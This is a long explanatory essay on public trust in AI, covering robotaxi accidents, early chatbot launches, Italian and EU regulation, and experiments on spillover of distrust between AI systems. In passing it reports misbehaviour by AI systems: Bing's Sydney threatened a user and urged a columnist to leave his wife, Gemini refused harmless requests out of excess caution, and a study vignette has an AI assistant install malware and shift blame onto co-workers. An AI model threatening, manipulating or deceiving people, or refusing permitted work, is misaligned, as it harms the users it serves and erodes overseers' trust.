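The Cruise accident does not seem to have turned San Franciscans against robotaxis in general, since Waymo, which ran a similar service on the same streets, expanded afterwards. It opened its service to everyone in the city in June 2024, while federal regulators were investigating cases in which its cars appeared to disobey traffic controls, according to The Star's *Waymo robotaxi service opens to all in San Francisco* (2024). In 2025 the mayor invited Waymo onto Market Street, where the Cruise accident had happened.

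Local opinion moved strongly in favour of self-driving cars. GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group that supports robotaxis, polled voters in September 2023, shortly before the Cruise accident, and again in July 2025. Support for autonomous vehicles rose from 44% to 67% and opposition fell from 51% to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). GrowSF's stake in the result is a reason for some suspicion, but the 45-point swing in net support is far too large to be sampling error.

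The polls cannot show whether support dropped in October 2023 and then recovered over the next 21 months. Their questions were also about autonomous vehicles, not either company. San Franciscans polled in 2023 could have been thinking of Cruise or Waymo, but by 2025 Cruise had gone, so some of the increase may have come from the departure of the company people liked less. GrowSF blames earlier scepticism partly on incidents involving Cruise. If that is correct, Cruise had been hurting Waymo's reputation even before the October accident. Laboratory experiments can isolate this kind of spillover better than two polls nearly two years apart.

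AAA's national surveys found no jump in fear after Cruise's accident either. Fear was 68% in the 2023 survey and 66% in January 2024, three months after the accident. With AAA's usual sample size, the surveys could have missed a real increase of three or four points, but they would probably have detected one close to the ten-point rise of 2018.

Over a longer period, though, Americans outside San Francisco have become warier of full automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which used samples of about 2,000 drivers a year and the same definitions throughout, reports that trust in fully self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis declined. Trust in systems that help a human driver with steering and speed increased, as did comfort with driverless trains, so Americans did not turn against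 automation in general.

The charity also had answers from 316 drivers who were surveyed twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. They were not a representative sample, but because the same people answered both times, a change in who responded cannot explain the difference in results. When asked which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning, about 34% chose one of the two self-driving levels the first time. The charity's breakdown of how their answers changed implies that about 25% did the second time.

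Gallup, a polling company, found a similar decline when it repeated its questions. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 28% of Americans in 2018 thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars, compared with 19% in October 2025. The share willing to own or lease a driverless car stayed at 19%.

Media coverage of Waymo's mistakes may have contributed to fear of self-driving cars. The AAA Foundation gives this as a likely explanation but did not test it. Citing a 2025 blog post about Waymo, it mentions robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, drove through an active police scene and made illegal U-turns. Fear also does not depend on an accident nearby. The Uber and Cruise accidents both happened in the United States, yet Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with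 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

The authorities have been milder with Waymo than California was with Cruise. In July 2026, Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress, proposed federal rules that would let robotaxi companies operate only if they run live emergency hotlines and quickly block their cars from an area when emergency services ask, according to GrowSF. San Francisco's mayor supports the rules.

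### What people learn from riding and watching

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, but national estimates vary. Gallup put the share at 10% in October 2025. Batur and Pendyala put it at about 7% in early 2026, from a survey of 8,567 adults. The Pew Research Center put it at 5% in February 2026, from a survey of 5,119 adults (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In the same survey, 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. This figure is not directly comparable with AAA's series, which measures how many people are "afraid", a stronger word than "uncomfortable".

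Pew found that 40% of people with experience of a driverless car felt very or extremely comfortable about taking a ride, but only 5% of other adults did. Some of that gap must come from self-selection, since people who are afraid of driverless cars are unlikely to order a robotaxi. But Kothari reported in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that a January 2026 survey also found more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates, and that comparison includes residents who have never ridden in a driverless car.

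Having driverless cars nearby is not enough to earn public trust, as Los Angeles shows. Waymo operates there too, but MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had used a driverless taxi in the previous year and that most remained sceptical of the taxis' safety. The county is huge and the service is newer there than in San Francisco, so many residents may rarely see the cars.

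San Franciscans had years to watch self-driving cars stop at crossings and yield to cyclists. GrowSF's poll *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) found that the most common reason supporters gave was that the cars drive more safely than humans. Outsiders can check this against crash records. In July, Axios (2026) reported that a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers.

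Neither kind of reassurance was available in the earlier controversies. People can see robotaxis drive well several times a day on the same street, but patients at the Royal Free could not watch DeepMind handle their records, and ScatterLab's users could not inspect the messages that went into Lee Luda. Even when a company keeps its promises about patient records, the patients cannot see it doing so. There was also no benchmark for judging a data deal comparable to the crash rate of human drivers.

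## The first general chatbots, 2022 to 2024

Developers of general chatbots, which will discuss any subject, could not show the public a good record before launch in a way comparable to robotaxi companies, which can let people watch their cars for years before offering rides. Chatbot developers could keep a system private, release it in stages, or open it to everyone and correct its faults afterwards. By the autumn of 2022, Google, OpenAI and Meta had each tried a different option. ChatGPT's success that winter pushed the industry towards early public release.

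### GPT-2 and LaMDA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more, but even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might abuse the model, including fake news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version.

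OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give people time to discuss the risks. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and looking for harm after each one. The full model came out in November 2019. By then, Synced (2019) reported, OpenAI had concluded that people found GPT-2's writing convincing and that machine-written text was hard to detect, but had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

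People who worked on the release still disagree about what that result means. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the original concern "a misplaced worry", although one that led OpenAI to its later strategy. In 2025 the company had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated view of how AI would develop. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons of each was already iterative deployment. The absence of misuse can't settle the argument, because it would have followed whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

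Google was more cautious with LaMDA, a conversational model it had announced in 2021. By late 2022, outsiders could try it only in a few narrow demonstrations. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked their managers whether the company had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk" of a system that could give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Smaller start-ups had less to lose, according to Gizmodo (2022).

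OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 because of the potential harm to other people, while Google's stated reasons for holding back included the risk to its own reputation. Reputational risk is a fragile reason to wait, because once a competitor's chatbot is popular, a company that holds back starts to look slow, which also damages its reputation.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised its ability to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles, but users soon found that it also produced plausible nonsense and some offensive text. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

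OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks later. It made things up too, but it reached a million users in five days.

One likely reason for the different receptions is that Meta promised more than OpenAI did. On Galactica's launch day, LeCun wrote that it would generate a paper with relevant references and formulas from whatever text a user typed. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research preview, and the first limitation listed in its launch post was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Meta had given similar warnings, including a notice on the demonstration site. In the technical notes published with the model, Meta AI (2022) cautioned against using Galactica in products without safeguards because it might hallucinate, or make up false information. But LeCun's promise of a finished paper was hard to reconcile with those warnings.

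The audience also affected how each model was received. Meta offered Galactica to scientists, who could spot invented references and considered them a serious fault. Many early ChatGPT users wanted poems or jokes, which cannot be wrong in the same way. Where accuracy mattered, ChatGPT's reception was much closer to Galactica's. Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with it because too many were incorrect.

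Error rates alone probably do not explain the difference. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific literature. Pineau blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver, and said Meta should have published a guide to responsible use. But Pineau had an interest in defending the model. ChatGPT was also a better product in some respects, since OpenAI had used human ratings to train it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Two launches are too few to show how much each factor contributed, but the importance of clear explanation fits what Prissé and colleagues found with imaginary AI companies.

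Meta became more careful for a while. When it released its next model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access. LeCun said this was because people had, in roughly his words, "thrown vitriol" at the company over Galactica. Someone leaked the model a week later, and Meta dropped the restriction in July, when it released Llama 2 for commercial use.

### The argument over iterative deployment

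OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, made the company's case for early release. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company argued that nobody can plan for such systems in the abstract, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It said developers should therefore release weaker systems first and correct their mistakes while the stakes are low, so that they never have only one chance to get it right. Gradual release would also give the public and lawmakers time to see what the technology does and write rules for it.

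The argument for releasing chatbots early to learn from them assumes that AI improves steadily, as OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained two years after ChatGPT's launch. With steady progress, developers can use each system to prepare for the next, but if AI improves in a sudden jump, they learn little from today's chatbots about what comes after it, and an early release mainly adds risk. OpenAI called ChatGPT's launch a "Rorschach test" because people saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

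OpenAI also had some evidence from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which it had offered to developers since June 2020 through a service it could monitor. In 2022 it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had worried a lot about disinformation, but it also found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. This is a good reason to let outsiders use a system before deciding what is dangerous about it, but a weaker reason to open one to everyone, because OpenAI learned this from a service it could restrict.

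In *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, Sample (2026) reports a warning from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, that an accident could shatter confidence in AI. He said commercial pressure was leading companies to release tools before they fully understood the flaws, which raised the risk of such an accident. The *Hindenburg* was a German airship that burned in 1937, killing 36 people and ending public confidence in airships.

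One weakness of the comparison is that aeroplanes were already replacing airships in 1937, so travellers could give up airships without giving up flying. People who use AI for their work have no such substitute. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, and Waymo kept growing after Cruise's accident. However, that accident injured one person, and an AI accident that killed hundreds might have a different effect.

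MIRI, a research institute that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has a more basic objection. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, it argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely, because they can't learn from their mistakes if the first serious one kills everyone.

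The two sides would accept different evidence. OpenAI points to problems it found only through real use, and to the steady pace of improvement between models. It has said it would reconsider if the harms of release, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how it would measure this. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the company to an oil firm that keeps pumping while promising to act once climate change becomes a crisis. The essay raises the question of whether such a firm's profits would bias it towards waiting for a final proof that never comes.

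An accident at one company that reduced trust in the others would be evidence for Wooldridge's warning. The lack of such an accident so far is only mildly reassuring, because systems are becoming more powerful and more widely used. MIRI thinks a good record with weak systems is weak evidence about much stronger ones, so even decades of harmless chatbots might not count. Past launches can't resolve that part of the disagreement, because it is about the future, but they can show whether developers needed a public release to find a given fault or could have found it in a smaller trial.

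Early chatbot launches can also show whether releases speed up a race between developers, which OpenAI listed as a reason to change course. According to a news report carried by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered launching its chatbot in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of a similar project at Anthropic led Altman to ask for a launch as soon as possible, and staff had about two weeks to prepare. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a launch so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. In a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000.

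Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He called this "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, study such decisions as costly signals, which are statements or actions that are credible because the sender would lose something by going back on them. They contrasted Anthropic's delay with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke elsewhere, including a fast track through Google's internal reviews. The delay may have shown that Anthropic meant what it said about safety, but it did not prevent the race. OpenAI released a chatbot first, and Anthropic followed in March 2023.

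Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that iterative deployment was controversial at first but had since become the industry standard. That is broadly right, and competition is one reason for the shift. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) links this change to the race between companies. Developers still hold back some models, however. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2 based on guesses about future misuse, whereas Anthropic had already seen what its model could do.

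### Bard's error and Bing's hostility

Within weeks, Google gave up its caution and announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken them in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

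Investors who sold Alphabet's shares were probably reacting mainly to a new competitor, although headlines blamed Google's error. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the day before, and investors had reason to wonder whether Google could defend its most profitable business. The error made Google look unready, but a mistake about a telescope can hardly explain so large a fall. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts, and Microsoft's shares suffered no comparable fall when these came out. Alphabet's shares had recovered by May.

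The episode also hurt morale. Mollman (2023) reports that staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a March meeting, after a demonstration described in the article as "demoralizing". Google had kept LaMDA private partly to protect its reputation, then embarrassed itself by hurrying to catch up.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, told a *New York Times* columnist during a two-hour conversation that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It insulted other users and threatened one who had published its instructions. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the system or lead it to adopt a tone its designers had not intended.

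On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It raised the conversation limit to six within days and to 30 by June, as its engineers gained confidence in the system.

This episode supports OpenAI's argument fairly well. Microsoft discovered a fault through public use and quickly contained it, and nobody is known to have come to serious harm. Seven years after Tay, the company had prepared for users who tried to make a chatbot say something racist, but less well for long conversations. However, it might not have needed a public release to find the fault. It had already tested Sydney in India, and might have learned of the problem by reading user complaints, since one about the chatbot's rude behaviour was posted on its own support forum in November 2022.

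### Gemini's pictures and ChatGPT's voice

Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024 and let it create pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Other requests produced similarly implausible pictures of popes and American founding fathers. On 22 February, about three weeks after introducing the feature, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

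The problem arose partly because Google was trying to avoid an older controversy. Earlier image generators had tended to show white men when asked for a doctor or a chief executive, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Google said it had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". In late August, Google began to restore the ability to generate pictures of people, using a new model, at first for paying subscribers.

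By Google's account, this was a competence failure. Many conservatives in the United States saw it as an integrity failure because they thought the pictures revealed a political bias that Google had deliberately built in. Better historical accuracy would fix the competence problem but do little to address the suspicion of bias. Whatever the immediate damage, Gemini had clearly positive net trust among American adults by 2026.

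OpenAI's dispute with Scarlett Johansson in May 2024 was about integrity from the start. The company demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT, and many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, resembled the actress, who had voiced an AI companion in *Her*. Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. Johansson then disclosed that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September and she had refused. OpenAI withdrew Sky and denied copying her voice.

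TechTarget's *AI companies losing public trust in safety* notes that the *Washington Post* soon cited records supporting OpenAI's denial, which showed that the company had hired another actress for the part months before Altman approached Johansson. The records rebut the charge that OpenAI cloned her voice, but Altman's post still made it easy to suspect that the company welcomed the resemblance. Because the controversy depended on what people thought OpenAI had intended, it could damage trust even if the company had told the truth about the recording.

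The effect of Johansson's complaint on trust is hard to isolate from other news. In the same period Jan Leike, who led work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The TechTarget article also cites a poll by Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, in which 55% of 3,000 American adults believed AI companies were not considering ethics when developing the technology. The poll dates from November 2023, six months before the dispute, so the complaint may have confirmed that opinion but cannot have created it. In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI was having a positive effect on their lives, so many people evidently liked the products but doubted the companies.

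### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, was the first European authority to act against these chatbots. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It said Replika posed risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and had no real age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

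On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land recounts. Ten days later Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI, which responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The regulator also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and complained that the company did not inform people properly or keep out young children.

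On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to:

- publish a clear notice about how it used personal data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
- let people object to the use of their data and ask for corrections or deletion
- ask users their age, and prepare a stronger age check
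- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had met the country's most urgent conditions. Three days earlier, the company had given users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may have planned the setting anyway, but the timing suggests that pressure from Italy at least sped up its release.

Much later, in December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first for generative AI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The violations included training without a legal basis and failing to report the March 2023 leak to the regulator. OpenAI had also not run the required information campaign, and the Garante ordered a six-month campaign across the Italian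 media, as Lewis Silkin (2025) describes.

OpenAI challenged the decision. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The court based its decision on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains how the rule applied to OpenAI. The company set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided on the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before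 that recognition. The judge disagreed and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, as other national regulators had accepted in their own cases.

The Irish authority can still take up the original complaints, so the judgment does not clear OpenAI. But three years after the emergency order, the company had no fine to pay because it had opened an office in the EU. Clearview AI also avoided paying its European fines, in its case because it had no office there.

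The Garante's quick order achieved more than the penalty it took much longer to impose. OpenAI had a strong reason to meet the conditions while Italians could not use ChatGPT, and it did much of what the regulator wanted within a month. The case is poor evidence about trust, though, because the Garante acted on its own reading of the law, and neither the order nor its annulment depended on what Italians thought of the company.

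### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. The successive drafts show what changed.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | No separate rules, because duties depend on what a system is for |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states | Exempts general-purpose systems unless someone sells them for a regulated use |
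| December 2022 | Council's position | Extends some requirements to systems that may become part of high-risk products, with the details to follow later |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Creates direct duties for developers of "foundation models", including a summary of copyrighted training data |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Sets duties for all general-purpose models and further ones for models that pose "systemic risk" |

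Governments had already been discussing general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT launched. Officials had settled the Council's text of the AI Act in November 2022, before the launch, and ministers formally adopted it six days after. Without ChatGPT, the act would probably still have covered general-purpose systems, but by extending the rules for high-risk uses.

The change came in the first half of 2023, before the European Parliament had settled its position on the AI Act. By then, millions of Europeans had used ChatGPT, which did not fit the act's categories. It could write a school essay or a job advertisement, and other companies could build products on its underlying model. In April, leading members of Parliament published an open letter promising rules tailored to very powerful models. The text Parliament adopted in June regulated the model itself, whatever people used it for.

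That approach almost failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for these models, partly to protect European developers. Italy's government was opposing binding rules for the kind of technology that the country's independent regulator had blocked in March. The compromise in December kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and summarise its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The law came into force in August 2024, and these duties began to apply a year later.

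Judging by the dates, the main cause was a new product, and scandal played a smaller part. Bing's hostile conversations and the Italian order kept chatbots in the news while Parliament was drafting, but the final duties cover documentation, copyright and large-scale risk. They have little to do with a chatbot declaring its love or a leak of conversation titles. ChatGPT drew lawmakers' attention much as one of Birkland's focusing events would, but it did so by becoming popular.

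Google also changed its policy because the public had shown that it would accept a chatbot that made mistakes. No scandal had forced Google to keep LaMDA private, and it released a chatbot even though the scandal over Galactica, only weeks old, was a new reason not to.

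## Experiments on whether one AI failure lowers trust in others

In experiments, bad news about one AI system makes people think worse of others. Researchers choose at random who reads the bad news, so other events cannot explain the effect. But ChatGPT became hugely popular within weeks of Galactica's failure, which suggests that people judged those two systems separately. Most of the experiments asked about AI systems rather than the companies that make them.

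### Algorithmic transference

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In a typical study, half the participants read that an algorithm had made mistakes in a government service, and the other half read that a person had. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or another person) was to make mistakes in the same job elsewhere.

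One text came from a news report about Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants who read this version rated the chance that an algorithm in Kentucky would miscalculate benefits at 5.32 on average. Those who read that a person had made the cut rated the chance that a person in Kentucky would miscalculate benefits at 4.84. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78), although each group read about a different case. Across the studies, the gap ranged from about half a point to one point.

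Longoni and her co-authors call this effect algorithmic transference and attribute it to how alike people think AI systems are. In one study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work 5.60 out of 7 for similarity to one another, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. That difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected mistakes. Participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI showed the effect as much as those who scored badly.

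Another study, of 403 people, tested the explanation directly. To give everyone the same starting error rate, it first told them that American states miscalculate 35% to 40% of unemployment benefits. Participants then read that a review had found most of Michigan's calculations wrong. One group read that an algorithm had made the calculations, and the other that a person had. Half of each group also read a note stressing that the algorithms, or the people, doing this work in different states had little in common. In the algorithm version, the reason given was that states used different contractors. All participants then rated the chance of mistakes in Arkansas.

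| What participants read | Another algorithm | Another person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure only | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| The failure and the note | 4.64 | 4.45 | 0.19 |

With the note, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Longoni and colleagues argue that a general dislike of algorithms would have produced a gap even with the note, so perceived similarity must matter. That is reasonable, but participants read that these algorithms would be hard to put in one group, which came close to telling them how to answer. A developer that said the same about itself after a rival's accident would probably be less convincing.

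The main studies also lacked a group that read about no failure, so some of the gap may have existed before anyone read the bad news. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) shows how large such a starting difference can be. In surveys from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned no failure, Americans rated their trust in the leaders of police precincts at 4.53 out of 7, but at 3.73 when the question described precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". For companies, the drop was 0.42 points.

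This problem is especially serious for a smaller study in which Longoni and colleagues asked about trust itself. After reading about a failure to prevent child abuse, participants rated their trust in another police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Much of that difference may simply reflect dislike of the police using AI.

### What a neutral story adds

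*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) adds a comparison with humans. Participants read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and its co-workers got the blame for the disruption. In the other, it installed ordinary software and the day passed normally.

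In the first experiment, 720 people rated how likely assistants in general were to act immorally. The bad story raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with Longoni's finding that people generalize more from AI failures than from human ones.

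In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. The bad story raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans barely changed (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But even after reading about a malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans. Participants also had a lifetime of experience with humans, so one story about an office assistant should not have changed their view of humans in general.

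Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for spillover in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments, people again generalised more widely from AI errors than from comparable human errors, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people lost less confidence in an algorithm after an error if it could learn.

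The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people think all AI systems are alike, a developer has to show that its own system differs from the one that failed. If they think AI cannot learn, showing that someone has found and fixed the fault should help. Both explanations could be true, but Dai's better supports iterative deployment, as long as the public hears about the corrections as well as the errors.

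Spillover also seems to occur when people actually use several systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people in the experiment *One Bad Apple* (2024) who saw one algorithm perform poorly on prediction tasks became less willing to use unrelated ones.

### From systems to developers

People may lose trust in chatbots without losing trust in OpenAI or Google. The closest test of this is a study by Longoni and colleagues, in which 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make the same mistake. The ratings were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The last two did not differ significantly.

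Participants mostly assumed that people were behind the brand's mistakes. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a scandal the public blames on executives should reduce trust in other developers less than one it blames on the technology. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice might then harm rival developers more than a secretive data deal would. But the study did not present the brand as an AI developer, and people associate a real company with its products, its owners and years of news.

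Some evidence also suggests that people distinguish between AI companies. In Morning Consult's polling, Gemini's net trust was well above Meta AI's. In the Michigan study, the gap disappeared when participants read that different contractors had trained the algorithms, so people may be willing to judge makers separately once they are told about the difference.

Wang and Laufer (2025) argue in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* that a crisis spreads from one company to another when two conditions hold. First, the troubled company must bring the other to mind, for instance because both are in the same industry or country or advertise themselves in the same way. Second, people must see the problem as typical of the whole group. They list five kinds of crisis that meet the second condition: fake or misleading content, job losses, technical failures, breaches of privacy, and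 discrimination.

Wang and Laufer's theory implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are badly exposed to each other's scandals, because they share an industry, a country and much of their marketing. But Wang and Laufer illustrate the theory with crises that they believe spread, and these examples cannot show how often crises stay contained. Some of the examples are also weak. Wang and Laufer write that the Cruise accident pushed down the share prices of Waymo and Zoox, but neither company had publicly traded shares, since Alphabet owned Waymo and Amazon owned Zoox.

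People sometimes blame the person using an AI rather than the AI itself. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician made an error, trust in the technician fell, but the changes in trust in the AI and in the two as a team were not statistically significant. A developer that sells to hospitals or the police may partly escape blame in the same way, because the public sees the professional who uses its software rather than the developer.

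The experiments therefore make a good case for spillover between AI systems, but only an indirect one for spillover between developers.

### Whether good news helps

Companies often try to recover from bad publicity by announcing something impressive. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how 1,491 American adults reacted to such news in March and April 2024. Each participant read three short texts, about language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science. After each text, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided."

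| Subject | AI text | Other science text | How much lower trust was for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Dating | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 standard deviations |

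Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary, the gap was small in medicine and very large in dating. Most of the medical gap was associated with people finding the AI text less exciting and less beneficial to humanity. For language, fear was the largest single factor.

Nikolova and Angrisani did not ask about trust beforehand, and every participant read some kind of news, so the study cannot show whether the AI texts raised or lowered anyone's trust. It therefore does not establish that good news about AI lowers trust. The pairs of texts were also poorly matched outside medicine. Trusting a finding about babies means believing it is true, whereas trusting GPT-4 means being willing to rely on a product. The dating text was not really good news, since it came from an article about why romance with a chatbot is complicated.

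The results suggest that good news about AI has the best chance of helping when the benefit is obvious. Americans trusted an AI cancer test almost as much as a comparable advance without AI, but an announcement that a chatbot has become more capable may frighten people more. Even people who trust a cancer test may still not forgive its maker for a scandal, and the trust asymmetry is another reason to doubt that good news could undo the damage.

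### Apologies and openness

An apology should repair more trust when people blame a failure on a lack of skill than when they blame it on a lack of integrity. An apology admits fault and promises improvement. Both can help after a competence failure, because people know that skilled organisations make mistakes, and a developer can learn to test its products better. After an integrity failure, the admission confirms that the company was willing to deceive or disregard people, and they now have reason to doubt its promise.

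Researchers can measure how much more trust an apology restores when people think a company was careless than when they think it lied. Every participant reads about the same harm, but some are told that the company was careless and others that it lied. Within each group, some then read an apology and others a denial or no response. Because the harm is the same for everyone, its severity cannot explain the difference in restored trust.

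A real apology is harder to assess than one in an experiment because the company also chooses how to describe what it did. In 2017, DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS, but its critics were complaining about secrecy. If apologies work better for competence failures, companies have an incentive to present every failure as a failure of competence.

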